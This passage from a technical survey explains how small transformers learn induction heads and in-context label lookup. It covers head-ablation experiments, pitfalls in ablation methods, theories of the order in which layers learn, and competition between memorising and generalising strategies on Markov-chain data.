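Unlike random weights, zero weights produce zero scores whatever the columns contain, so the test by Xing and colleagues does fix the attention map, but only in the first layer. A fixed map in that layer is no obstacle in principle, since a previous-token head also has the same map for every prompt. The third version froze the attention in all layers at random patterns, so its failure doesn't show which layer needs attention that depends on content. Clamping a first-layer head to the previous-token pattern during training, which the next section covers, is a closer test.

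### Which tokens the first layer depends on

A much smaller intervention is to change one input token slightly and measure how much each column changes after the first layer. This gives a partial derivative, which depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

von Oswald and colleagues tracked this sensitivity while training their two-layer models, which had attention layers only. Shortly before the error dropped, each column became sensitive to the token after it and remained insensitive to other tokens elsewhere in the prompt. The order of events fits the idea that the second layer can't do regression until the first has copied the labels. It is still only a correlation, since they didn't block the copying to see whether the drop would fail to happen.

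After the drop, the model's error matched that of one step of gradient descent, not two. On merged prompts, however, the paper's models with two linear attention layers did better than two ordinary gradient steps. The model therefore does one less layer of regression in the separate format, as we would expect if the first layer does the copying. The matching error alone would be weak evidence for this division of work, but the sensitivity measurement also supports it.

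Training took about ten times as long as on merged prompts, and its speed varied a lot with the random starting weights. It succeeded only with softmax attention in the first layer. Linear attention failed there even though suitable linear weights exist (Proposition 3), so the difficulty must be in finding them. This may be because a softmax layer with small weights starts out by averaging, whereas a linear layer with small weights outputs almost nothing. The averaging gives each column a little information from its neighbour, which training can then strengthen.

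### Forwards without a mask, backwards with one

In these models, each input reads forwards, from the label after it. A causal mask rules this out and leaves only the backward direction of the lookup circuit:

```
                  x_i column reads     y_i column reads     pair ends up in
no mask           y_i (forwards)       x_i (backwards)      either column
causal mask       not allowed          x_i (backwards)      y_i column
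```

Without a mask, tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens, so an input can attend to its own label. The loss doesn't penalize this when it measures only the prediction for the query.

In their follow-up on masked models, von Oswald and colleagues used linear probes to look for backward copying in models that predicted the next observation in a sequence. A linear probe is a simple readout used to recover one quantity from a column. After the first layer, a probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly from the column at position 50, but its error rose quickly for older observations.

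In a modified version of the task, each observation revealed only part of the underlying state, so a good prediction had to combine several of them. Probes could now recover observations 46 to 49 from the same column, so the first layer had gathered more of the past when the task required it. A probe can detect information that later layers ignore, but they probably use this information, since the amount gathered changed with the demands of the task.

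### Removing heads from a trained lookup model

Singh and colleagues removed parts of their models after training. The models have two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each prompt contains two example-label pairs and a query, with five possible labels. The full trained model was right 99.99% of the time.

One experiment tested whether the first layer contributes to the answer directly or only through the second layer. Each prompt was run twice. The first run stored the second layer's attention weights and value vectors. The second run set the first layer's output to zero but used the stored weights and vectors in the second layer. This removed the first layer's direct path to the output while preserving its effect on the second layer. Accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%, so by the end of training the first layer affects the answer almost entirely through the second.

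They then switched off second-layer heads in two ways, removing one head at a time or keeping only one:

| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except Head 3 | about 98% |
| All except one of the others | almost unchanged |
| Only Head 3 | about 98% |
| Only Head 2 | 75% |

Guessing between the two labels in the prompt would give 50% accuracy. Head 3 can do nearly the whole task alone, and so can the other seven heads together. From the removals alone, we would wrongly conclude that Head 3 adds about two percentage points and the other heads nothing.

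These removals are misleading because the heads' contributions add up. Suppose that on some prompt Head 3 gives the right label a lead of 6 over the wrong one, and the other heads together add 4. Removing either Head 3 or all the others still leaves the right label ahead, so accuracy doesn't change. When Singh and colleagues switched heads on one by one, from strongest to weakest, the model's loss fell with each addition, even when they left out Head 3. Researchers have found similar redundancy when pruning heads from deeper models.

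The extra heads are not necessary for the task. Models that had only one working second-layer head throughout training also became almost perfect, though somewhat later.

Another intervention separates errors in where a head attends from errors in what it copies. Singh and colleagues kept one second-layer head at a time and replaced its attention weights with perfect ones, which put all the attention on the correct label. This cut head 3's errors on the 78,400 training sequences from 1,553 to 58, so nearly all of its original errors came from not attending to the right place. But head 7 reached only 71% accuracy even with perfect attention, because it copies labels unreliably.

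### What the second layer gets from the first

The attention maps of this model show three previous-token heads in the first layer, Heads 1, 2 and 5. To see what each group of first-layer heads supplies, Singh and colleagues removed it while restoring either the second layer's original attention weights or its original value vectors:

| First-layer heads removed | Attention weights restored | Value vectors restored |
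|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

Removing the previous-token heads does little harm if the second layer keeps its original attention weights. These heads therefore mainly determine where the second layer attends, as in the hand-set circuit.

Removing the other five first-layer heads from the trained model cuts accuracy to 34%, even though the second layer still attends to the right places. These heads must therefore help prepare the content that the second layer copies, so the first layer does more than pairing. The hand-set circuit has no such preparation, and the label stays in its own column until the second layer copies it.

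The effects in the left-hand results are also not additive, since removing all eight heads does less damage (55%) than removing the five (34%). The previous-token heads apparently interfere with copying when the others are absent.

To trace the connections between individual heads, Singh and colleagues left one head on in each layer, again with the original value vectors. Several combinations clearly beat guessing:

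```
first layer          second layer
Head 1        ->     Head 3
Head 2        ->     Heads 1, 2 and 3
Head 5        ->     Heads 1 and 3
```

The best pair, Head 2 followed by Head 3, reached 90%. Removing first-layer heads one at a time had shown a strong effect only for Head 2, because Heads 1 and 5 could each compensate for the loss of the other. The "previous-token head" and "induction head" of the standard account are thus roles that several heads share, and the heads do not work in fixed pairs.

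The strongest second-layer heads could also do most of the task alone in models trained from other random starting weights. But a prompt with two pairs is an easy test, because a weak head only has to favour one label over the other. Redundancy may therefore be easier to find here than with eight or thirty pairs.

### Other pitfalls in removing one head

Redundancy can hide a head's role, and other problems can distort the measurement. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined several of these problems in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. The main test was a copying task in which the prompt gives four random words, then repeats the first three, and the model has to predict the fourth.

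Deleting one head from GPT-2 requires setting its output to zero before the layer multiplies the joined outputs of all its heads by W_O, which mixes them. Setting a head-sized block of numbers to zero after this step removes a little of every head instead of all of one head. Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct method. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.06, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

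Accuracy is also too coarse a measure when a model is nearly perfect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so removing a head could make the right word much less likely without changing the top prediction. Huang therefore measured the right word's log probability. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, which corresponds to cutting the probability by about a third.

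The five largest effects out of 144 will look impressive even if they arise by chance, so Huang picked the heads using half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. The five heads had clearly larger effects than randomly chosen heads, which averaged 0.03, and other heads from the same layers, which averaged 0.05.

Removing these heads also made the model worse at arithmetic, so it is less clear that they are used specifically for copying. Removing them hurt copying more than arithmetic, but removing randomly chosen heads produced a difference at least as large in 8% of draws, and in 27% when Huang repeated the test with more prompts. This question mostly doesn't arise in small models trained on a single task, because their heads aren't used for any other task.

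Setting the output of a head or layer to zero gives later layers an input they never received in training, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect their response to unfamiliar input. This may be why Singh and colleagues measured only 11% accuracy after removing the whole first layer, below the 20% expected from guessing among all five labels. Replacing a head's output with its average over many prompts removes prompt-specific information while keeping the input to later layers closer to normal.

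## The order in which the two layers learn their jobs

Accuracy on label lookup stalls for a long time during training and then jumps to nearly 100%. In the models of Singh and colleagues, whose prompts contain two of five possible labels, accuracy stalls at about 50%. By then the model has learned to choose between the two labels in the prompt, but not to tell which one belongs to the query. It gives each a probability of about one half, so the loss stalls at log 2. Reddy's models similarly guess among the eight labels in the prompt.

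This kind of guessing requires neither pairing nor matching. Even with uniform attention, the second layer brings all the prompt's labels into the query's column, and the readout only has to favour the labels present there. The first layer can also contribute directly to the output. Singh and colleagues cut this direct path at different stages of training and found that the path helped early on but not at the end.

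The two attention patterns of the lookup circuit then seem to appear together. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 layers on sequences whose tokens are random vectors. The query resembles one hidden token, and the model must predict the token that comes after that hidden token. In the models that solved the task, the scores for previous-token and induction heads stayed near chance while the loss was on a plateau, and rose just as the loss fell.

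Attention maps may not show which layer learns first. While the first layer still averages uniformly, even strong matching barely changes the query's attention, as we saw in the section on hand-set lookup weights. We therefore need to track the parameters themselves.

### A loss with three nested steps

Reddy adds a readout of strength c to the formula for the query's attention in the hand-set lookup circuit, and works out the loss. Let L be the total number of labels, of which N appear in the prompt. The readout multiplies the attention on each label by c and applies a softmax over all L labels:

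```
match score      s  =  b · e^a / (e^a + N)

readout's score for
  the right label              c · e^s / (e^s + 2N)
  another label in the prompt  c · 1 / (e^s + 2N)
  a label not in the prompt    0

loss  =  log( 1 + (N − 1) e^(−z) + (L − N) e^(−z′) )

z   =  c (e^s − 1) / (e^s + 2N)     lead over the prompt's other labels
z′  =  c e^s / (e^s + 2N)           lead over the absent labels
```

Pairing (a) acts only through the match score, where it is multiplied by b, and the match score affects the prediction only after being multiplied by c. At the start, all three parameters are zero, so changing b has no effect because c is zero, and changing a has no effect because b is zero. Only changing c can reduce the loss at this point, at a rate of (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)).

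For N = 8 and L = 32, the formula gives these slopes, where a slope is how fast the loss falls as one parameter increases:

| c, b, a | Slope for c | Slope for b | Slope for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| 5, 3, 3 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Each parameter has to grow before the loss slopes along the next one. While b is zero, the readout can separate the prompt's labels from the absent ones but can't reduce the loss below log N. Once all three parameters are moderately large, the loss is about twenty times as steep along a and b as before, because each parameter amplifies the effect of the others. This steepening produces the jump. Reddy simulated gradient descent on this loss and got the same slow start and sudden drop as in the trained network.

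The second layer learns during the plateau to attend to labels in general rather than items, but the jump does not depend on this. Reddy tested this in a reduced model whose attention depends on only three numbers, one of which controls how strongly the query attends to labels in general. The jump still happened with that number fixed at zero.

### As many labels in total as in the prompt

If L equals N, every prompt contains every label, so guessing among the prompt's labels is no better than guessing among all of them. The slope for c is then zero at the start, like the other two slopes. Reddy tested this case with eight labels. Two of six runs learned to use the prompt, and the other four slowly settled on a poorer solution. The full two-layer network also learned the task reliably when L was larger than N, but not when they were equal.

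The formula shows why the runs split. Near the starting point, z is proportional to the product of b and c, so the loss falls if both become positive or both become negative. A small random difference at the start determines which way a run goes. If both are negative, the query attends less to the right label, and the readout lowers the score of whatever receives attention. This favours the right label only weakly, because the lead z can never exceed |c|/2N (|c|/16 for eight pairs). If both are positive, z can approach c.

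The early guessing therefore seems to help the circuit form by moving c in the useful direction before matching begins. Other methods might have the same effect. Reddy suggests that weight tying, which uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, could align the readout from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary.

### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

In Reddy's simplified formula for the loss, the jump comes from an interaction between parts. Singh and colleagues tested this idea in a real network by clamping. At every training step, they replaced some activations with those a finished circuit would produce and trained the rest of the model as usual.

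The paper motivates this with a toy problem, simplified here from vectors to numbers. Training has to bring the product of three numbers u, v and w to 1, with the loss ½(1 − uvw)². The loss falls at a rate of vw(1 − uvw) as u increases. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, so there is a plateau. If we hold w at 1, the rate is about 0.1 and the plateau is shorter. If we hold both v and w at 1, the rate starts at 0.9 and shrinks smoothly as u approaches 1. A smooth loss curve therefore indicates that only one part still has to be learned.

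For the real experiment, they used a model with a single active head in the second layer:

| Clamped from the start | Loss while the rest learns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention | similar plateau and drop |
| First-layer attention and copying | sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| First layer and matching | smooth decline |
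| Copying of labels to the output | short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying of labels to the output | nearly smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude from these curves that three subcircuits interact: the first layer, the part that matches the query to the stored items, and the part that copies the label to the output. These subcircuits correspond roughly to a, b and c.

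Starting with a perfect previous-token pattern hardly speeds up learning (second row of the table). The head must also write the item into the label's column in a form that the second layer can distinguish from the label itself, and learning to do this takes much of the time. The parameter a describes only the attention pattern, not this writing step.

Clamping also shows what delays the jump in harder versions of the task. Adding more classes of items slowed only the learning of matching, while adding more possible labels slowed only the learning of copying. Both changes delayed the jump in the full model, so its timing alone would not have shown which step had slowed.

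These experiments establish that three parts have to come together, but not which one normally develops first.

### Readout first, first layer last

Muşat and colleagues prove an order of learning for their simplified version of lookup. The 19 numbers that summarise their model's weights, of which a, b and c end up largest, come from a symmetry in the training data. If all items, labels and positional codes are rotated, the data look the same on average, so the average gradient cannot depend on any particular direction within them. Weights that start at zero can therefore be described by these 19 numbers throughout training.

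To check whether the other 16 numbers help, Muşat and colleagues held them at zero and trained only a, b and c. The loss followed almost the same curve and dropped slightly earlier. They then analysed these three parameters mathematically, with further simplifications. Training follows gradient flow from zero, the loss is the squared error at the query alone, all vectors are perpendicular and of length one, and the query always matches the last pair in the prompt. (The model can't exploit that last fact by position, since the positional codes are random and the query has none.)

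A parameter counts as having emerged when it first reaches ½. The proof gives this order and these growth rates:

| Parameter | Time to emerge |
|---|---|
| c, readout | proportional to N |
| b, second-layer matching | proportional to N² |
| a, first-layer pairing | proportional to N², but later than b |

The readout can start learning immediately because the untrained second layer outputs the average of all 2N + 1 columns, and the right label makes up 1/(2N + 1) of that average. The slope for c is therefore of order 1/N, which gives a learning time of order N. By direct calculation of the squared error, the best use of this average reduces the loss by only 1/(2N + 3) of its initial value, or about 5% for eight pairs.

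It may seem odd that matching comes next, since the first layer hasn't yet learned to store the items that the query must match. But the weak traces left by an untrained, averaging first layer are enough to start with. In the prompt "A 0 B 1 A", the first layer's output contains these shares of A:

```
position         1      2      3      4      5
token            A      0      B      1      A
share of A     1.00   0.50   0.33   0.25   0.40
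```

The right label, 0, has twice the share of A that the wrong label, 1, has. If b increases, the query's attention shifts from 1 towards 0, and the prediction after the readout improves. The items' columns also attract attention, as explained in the section on hand-set lookup weights, but at this stage an improvement is enough, even if the circuit is far from working.

The trace is faint in a long prompt. If the query matches the last pair, the label's column contains the item at a strength of 1/(2N), and the query gives that column about 1/(2N) of its attention. The slope for b is proportional to the product of these two numbers, so b takes time of order N² to learn.

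Pairing comes last because a stronger trace is useful only if the second layer compares it with the query. The slope for a is proportional to both b and c, so the slope starts at zero and increases as b grows. Once b has grown, a catches up quickly.

A threshold of ½ is low. With eight pairs and a = b = ½, the query still gives the right label only about 6% of its attention, the same as without any training. The theorem therefore describes when the parameters begin to move, and the loss must drop later. Muşat and colleagues measured emergence times for different N using the same definition, and the results followed the predicted quadratic curve.

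### Earlier proofs that train one part at a time

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) had already found evidence for this order in *Birth of a Transformer*. They generated sequences of 256 characters with the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that within a sequence, each trigger character was always followed by the same character. That character changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to look it up earlier in the sequence. In their main experiment on order, they trained only three weight matrices: the key-query matrix of each layer and the matrix that maps the second layer's output to a prediction.

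Bietti and colleagues froze some of these matrices at their random starting values for the first 300 iterations and trained the others. The key-query matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had improved. The output matrix learned the right associations on its own, but accuracy stayed poor because attention was still nearly uniform. The second attention layer was easier to train with the first frozen than the first was with the second frozen. Training both together seemed to work better still.

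The first layer learned to attend to the previous character much sooner at positions below 64 than at later ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest this is because finding the first occurrence of each trigger is enough for the task, and that occurrence is usually near the start of the sequence. They also prove that three gradient steps can produce the circuit in a simplified setting with unlimited data: one on the output matrix, then one on the second layer, then one on the first.

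The proof in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* uses a training procedure that imposes a different order, training the first layer to completion before the second. The second layer still starts with a small positive b, and the slopes in the first layer are proportional to this initial value. If b started at exactly zero, the first layer would learn nothing, which agrees with Reddy's nested loss.

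The proof's main contribution is to explain how the first layer finds the right position to attend to. Suppose each sequence comes from a chain with two symbols. In half of the sequences each symbol repeats with probability 0.9, and in the other half it repeats with probability 0.1. For a position late in the sequence, the slopes are then proportional to:

```
attend to              slope
itself                  0
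one place back          0.64
two places back         0
three places back       0.41
```

The slope is largest for the previous position. In general, a slope measures how much information one token gives about another when the chain is known. Earlier tokens influence a token only through its immediate predecessor, so their slopes are smaller. The same argument covers prompts of inputs and labels, where each label depends only on its own input. In the second stage, b grows to the order of the logarithm of the sequence length, which makes matching sharp enough for the loss to approach its lowest possible value.

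*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) then extended the proofs to a model with multiple heads and a feed-forward network between its attention layers, trained on chains in which each token depends on several previous ones. The paper proves that gradient flow converges to a solution in which the first layer copies recent tokens, the feed-forward network selects the relevant ones, and the second layer compares them with the current context.

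A proof in which parts of the model are trained in stages shows that the circuit can be learned, but it can't establish the order in which the layers learn in ordinary training, where all the parameters change at once. The result of Muşat and colleagues is stronger evidence about the order because a, b and c can all change from the start, although the other 16 numbers are fixed.

### Markov sequences: two small biases

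*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* gives a different theory of how the circuit forms, for models trained on Markov chains. It considers the case where every sequence has a new chain, so memorising chains doesn't help. During the plateau, the model predicts overall token frequencies. It later jumps to predicting the frequencies of the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

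The theory reduces the transformer to eight parameters, plus a table for each layer that sets how attention depends on distance. The prediction is a weighted mixture of four sources: the current token, the first layer's output, the original tokens that the second layer retrieves, and the first-layer outputs that the second layer retrieves. Training quickly removes the current token from the mixture, because repeating it is a bad prediction on average. The other three sources each get about a third of the weight, and with uniform attention they all give the overall token frequencies.

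From this state, the slopes for the two attention layers are approximately:

```
first layer, a      F / (3N)
second layer, b     I · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N) / (3N)
```

N is the sequence length, and F and I are positive numbers that depend on the chains. A cruder calculation that replaces sums with their averages would give zero for both slopes and leave the model at a saddle point, where training would not favor the useful direction. The circuit starts to form because of the small corrections that this calculation omits.

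The bias in the first layer arises because the next token is slightly more likely than average to equal the one before the current token. In the two-symbol example above, the probability of returning after two steps is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in both kinds of chain. In the paper's ten-symbol setting, the effect is much weaker, and F is about 0.08. The first layer can use this regularity by attending to the previous token and sending it straight to the output. The head learns to attend to the previous token through this direct path, although the finished circuit doesn't use the path. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' finding, on a different task, that the first layer contributes directly to the output only early in training.

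The second layer's bias comes from traces left by the first layer's averaging, as in lookup. If a token often follows the current one, the average stored at that token's position slightly over-represents the current token. Each position i contributes about 1/i, so the total is about log N, the same harmonic sum that the 1/i weights give in regression.

To test the theory, the researchers replaced the second-to-last token in each sequence with a random one, which removes the first bias but hardly affects the second. As predicted, b still grew in proportion to training time t, while a now grew like t² because its growth depended on b. With both biases present, a and b start growing together, but b grows faster.

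The jump comes after a time of order N/log N if the loss counts only the prediction at the end of the sequence. If the loss counts the predictions at every position, as in language model training, the time is about 2N/(log N)², because many of those predictions have short contexts and steeper slopes. Experiments with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and relative positional encoding confirmed this scaling. More sophisticated optimisers and other positional encodings introduced effects that the theory does not capture.

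### Why one theory gives N² and the other N/log N

If the prompt doubles in length from 500 to 1,000, N² becomes four times as large, while N/log N grows by a factor of only 1.8. The two theories agree that b gets ahead of a, and that b can start because uniform averaging leaves traces. They disagree about the time mainly because their tasks provide different amounts of evidence:

| | Muşat and colleagues | *Distinct mechanisms* |
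|---|---|---|
| Places where a match helps | one label | every place where the current token occurred before |
| Strength of the trace | 1/(2N), at the end of the prompt | about 1/i at each position i |
| Slope for b | of order 1/N² | of order log N / N |
| Readout at the start | zero, must grow first | already outputs a mixture |
| Start of the first layer | must wait for b | has its own small bias |

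In lookup, only one label among the 2N + 1 columns carries the useful trace. In a Markov sequence, the current token has typically occurred many times, so the number of useful positions grows with N and makes up for the small attention each receives. This accounts for a factor of N, which is most of the difference.

The logarithm depends on where the matching item is. Muşat and colleagues place it in the last pair, where the trace is weakest. If the query matched a random pair, the average trace strength would be about log N/(2N), because early labels have much stronger traces. A rough calculation then gives a time of order N²/log N for b, still far longer than in the Markov case.

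The loss function also affects the timing. With squared error, c stops growing near 1 on the plateau, because a larger value would overshoot. Reddy's loss measures the log probability of the right label, so c can keep growing, and the slope for b gets steeper as c grows. If there are many more labels than examples, c increases at a rate of about 1/(2N) and b at about c/(2N²). These rates would bring b to 1 after a time of order N^1.5. This is only an estimate from the initial slopes, but it suggests that the quadratic law is specific to a particular setup and doesn't hold for induction heads in general.

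### How sudden the jump really is

These growth rates don't show whether the change is abrupt or just fast. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, where they study the first layer's job in isolation. They trained a single attention layer to output the previous token at every position, and varied the number of training sequences rather than training time.

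With softmax attention, the layer averaged uniformly until the number of training sequences reached about 300, then switched abruptly to copying the previous token. At that threshold, copying becomes a better solution than averaging. With linear attention, the layer first learned to average, and the copying pattern then sharpened gradually as the number of sequences increased. Softmax can therefore produce a sudden change even without a second layer.

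This is consistent with the smooth curves that Singh and colleagues saw when only one subcircuit had to learn, because those curves follow a single model through training, whereas Lavie and colleagues compare finished models trained on different amounts of data. Lavie and colleagues find no warning before the switch as the amount of data increases, but during training there are signs of the coming jump, such as the growth of the readout.

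*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the 19-number analysis to a transformer with a standard residual stream and to tokens that usually have a fixed partner, as "Alan" is often followed by "Turing". The model can therefore store some of the answers in its weights. For two layers with one head each, 28 numbers describe the key-query and output weights. The paper proves that weights that start in this 28-number form keep it throughout training. The proof doesn't cover random initialisation, but randomly initialised models moved towards this form in experiments.

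Four of the 28 numbers accounted for most of the learning. Three were again a, b and c, and the fourth let the model predict a token's usual partner directly from its weights. When Musat and colleagues restricted training to these four, the model learned in much the same way as without the restriction. The fourth number grew first and levelled off before the other three had changed much. After that, prompts with the usual partner produced almost no error and so gave the induction circuit almost no gradient. The circuit's gradient came mainly from the remaining prompts, so it formed later when there were fewer of them.

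## How the training data change the division of work

Pairing followed by matching is only one way to divide the work between two layers. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by Markov chains and found four strategies. Each model's training sequences came from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 randomly drawn chains, which the model could memorise.

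### Four strategies for one prompt

The strategies differ in whether the model memorises the training chains or generalises to any chain. They also differ in whether it uses the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states in the prompt.

Suppose the training set has only two chains, each with the states A and B. In the repeating chain, each state follows itself with probability 0.9. In the alternating chain, this probability is 0.1. For the prompt "A A A B B", ideal versions of the four strategies give these probabilities that the next state is B:

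| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalisation | (2 + 1) / (5 + 2) | 0.43 |
| Pair generalisation | (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) | 0.67 |
| Single-state memorisation | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Pair memorisation | 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 | 0.89 |

The generalising strategies count what happened in the prompt and add one to each count. The memorising strategies weight each stored chain by how probable it makes the prompt. This prompt contains three repeats and one change, so it is 81 times as probable under the repeating chain as under the other. Both chains visit A and B equally often, so single-state frequencies can't distinguish them, but random chains with more states usually differ in their frequencies.

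If the repeating chain produced the prompt, the right answer is 0.9, and pair memorisation gets close to it after five states. It needs little evidence because it only has to choose between known chains. For 128 chains with ten states each, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that pair memorisation is close to its best after about 100 states in the prompt, while pair generalisation becomes comparable only after about 10,000. However, on a chain that was not in the training set, memorisation retrieves the wrong probabilities.

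Park and colleagues shuffled the states in the prompt to find out which frequencies a model uses. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each state but breaks up the pairs, so a large change in the predictions means the model was using pairs.

### What each layer does

The researchers behind *Distinct mechanisms* traced the circuit for each strategy in models with one attention head and one MLP per layer. They took one connection between components at a time, replaced what it carried with the average over a batch of sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. The important connections suggest this division of work:

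| Strategy | First attention layer | First MLP | Second attention layer | Second MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalisation | averages the prompt | turns the average into a prediction | not needed | not needed |
| Single-state memorisation | averages the prompt | combines the average with the current state | minor role | helps to retrieve the stored probabilities |
| Pair generalisation | reads the previous state | encodes the pair | matches the current state | reads out the result |
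| Pair memorisation | reads the previous state | encodes the pair | averages the whole prompt | retrieves the stored probabilities |

Pair generalisation is the statistical induction head from the section on hand-set lookup weights, except that the second layer of the trained model matches mainly on the output of the first MLP, whereas the hand-set version works without that MLP.

In pair memorisation, the first MLP is essential. If each pair's encoding were just the sum of a vector for the previous state and a vector for the current one, averaging over the prompt would average the two parts separately. Only single-state frequencies would remain, and these are the same for the repeating and alternating chains. A nonlinear MLP can instead output 1 for a repeat and 0 for a change. The average for "A A A B B" is then 0.75, much closer to the 0.9 expected from the repeating chain than to the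 0.1 expected from the alternating one. The second MLP receives this average together with the current state, B, and can look up the stored probability that B follows B.

The researchers call the average a task vector. A task here means predicting one particular chain. In their models, the vector has 64 entries instead of one.

### Swapping task vectors

To test this account, they saved the second attention layer's output on one set of prompts and inserted it when the model ran on prompts from other chains. The model then predicted the next state by applying the first prompt's chain to the second prompt's current state. In the example above, inserting a task vector from an alternating prompt into "A A A B B" would change the likely next state from B to A. For single-state memorisation, swapping the first attention layer's output had a similar effect.

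A task vector could contain the pair frequencies themselves or just the identity of the chain. With few enough chains, linear readouts trained on the task vectors recovered the chain's identity well. They recovered the pair frequencies less well from task vectors than from vectors trained only to identify chains, so the model seems to keep mainly the identity.

In models trained on 64 or 128 chains, the traced connections alone could not reproduce the performance of pair memorisation, and restoring further connections helped only gradually. Swapping task vectors still worked in these models, so they probably do average and decode, but through a more complicated set of connections.

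### A race near 94 chains

The models first learn single-state generalisation, whatever the number of chains, K. If K is below about 94, they then start to memorise, at first from single states and gradually from pairs. If K is higher, an induction head forms suddenly.

The two circuits develop at different speeds. Memorisation takes longer when there are more chains, whereas the induction head takes about the same time for any K above the threshold. A simple model of their competition treats the prediction as a mixture:

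```
prediction  =  g × (induction head's prediction)
               + (1 − g) × (memorising circuit's prediction)
```

Training increases g when the induction head gives the correct next state a higher probability than the memorising circuit does. The gradient that reaches each circuit is proportional to its share of the mixture, so the leading circuit also learns faster. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would have become better. In 64 runs with 94 chains, the induction head either formed early or did not form within the 50,000 training iterations.

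Two interventions support this explanation. When the researchers slowed the learning of the first layer's attention to the previous state tenfold, without changing what the model computes, the threshold roughly doubled. Separately, they gave the second MLP the true identity of the chain, which sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold. The first intervention is the cleaner test because it gives the model no extra information.

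By a rough count, storage also doesn't seem to be the limit here. A ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities, so 94 chains have about 8,500, and the second MLP alone has about 33,000 weights.

The threshold depends on the setup. Park and colleagues used sequences twice as long and saw performance on new chains improve abruptly at about 64 chains.

### A capacity limit near 7,000 chains

Just above the first threshold, generalisation is temporary. When Park and colleagues trained on 128 chains, the error on new chains fell sharply after about 600 steps, then later rose again as the model shifted to pair memorisation, which predicts the training chains better than generalisation does. A weighted mixture of the four strategies matched the model's predictions almost exactly throughout training, so the model can shift gradually from one strategy to another.

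Generalisation lasts longer when there are more chains. In *Distinct mechanisms*, the time until memorisation took over grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. This implies that memorisation would never take over above about 7,000 chains. Models trained on more than about 256 chains memorised only some of them, and a straight line through the falling share reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The 7,000 and 5,000 figures are both extrapolations, but they agree fairly well.

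A simplified model was used to find what sets this limit. It receives neighbouring pairs directly and always averages over the whole prompt, so it can't form an induction head. Adding a hidden layer to its first MLP hardly changed the number of chains at which memorisation stopped being worthwhile, but removing one from its second MLP cut that number by a factor of ten. Lengthening the task vector raised the number roughly exponentially, up to 100 entries. The difficulty therefore lies in storing and retrieving so many tables of probabilities, not in recognising the chain. For 7,000 chains, these tables contain 630,000 free numbers, while the full transformer has only about 91,000 weights.

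The same averaging circuit can also generalise. Ten states form 100 possible pairs, so a task vector with 100 entries can store the frequency of every pair. With vectors of about this length and enough different chains, the simplified model did as well on new chains as the best possible pair generalisation. The full transformer could also generalise without matching when its second layer was forced to average uniformly, but it needed columns of about 100 entries, while an induction head can work with 64. A broad second-layer attention map therefore doesn't prove that the model has memorised.

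### Classes, repetition and variation in label lookup

A similar race can explain when a model learns label lookup. In Reddy's experiments on this, every class of items has a fixed label throughout training, and the prompt contains a labeled example from the query's class. The model can therefore answer perfectly either by looking up the label in the prompt or by remembering it. Reddy measured in-context learning with prompts containing new classes, and in-weights learning with queries whose class was almost always absent from the prompt.

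Three properties of the data favoured the prompt:

- With more classes, the model has more labels to memorise, so in-weights learning slows down.
- If items of the same class vary more, they are harder to classify from memory, which also slows in-weights learning.
- Repeating classes within a prompt speeds up in-context learning. With eight pairs and four examples of each class, for instance, the prompt contains only two different labels.

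When some training prompts lacked an example from the query's class, the model always ended up with in-weights learning, because lookup could not answer every query. When Reddy also included training prompts with entirely new classes, the model learned both methods, because neither was sufficient alone.

Skewed class frequencies can support both kinds of learning without such prompts. Suppose the k-th most common of 1,024 classes occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k^α. The shares of the training data are then:

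| Exponent α | Most common class | Ten most common classes | Rarer half of the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | 9% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 0.06% |

When the exponent α is 1, which is close to the distribution of words in text, the common classes appear often enough for the model to memorise them. The rare classes still cause enough errors for the model to learn lookup. Once lookup works, the loss is close to zero for all classes, so in-weights learning stops and the model never memorises the rare ones. At higher exponents, the rare classes contribute too little to the loss for lookup to form. At lower exponents, lookup forms only if there are enough classes to delay memorisation.

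In Reddy's runs, in-context learning did not fade later, probably because lookup already gives the exact answer, so switching to memory would not reduce the loss. In the Markov task, memorisation keeps an advantage because a finite prompt gives only a noisy estimate of the probabilities. Reddy suggests that larger models trained on a limited dataset may still memorise it slowly and lose some of their in-context ability.

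### When the answer is not in the prompt

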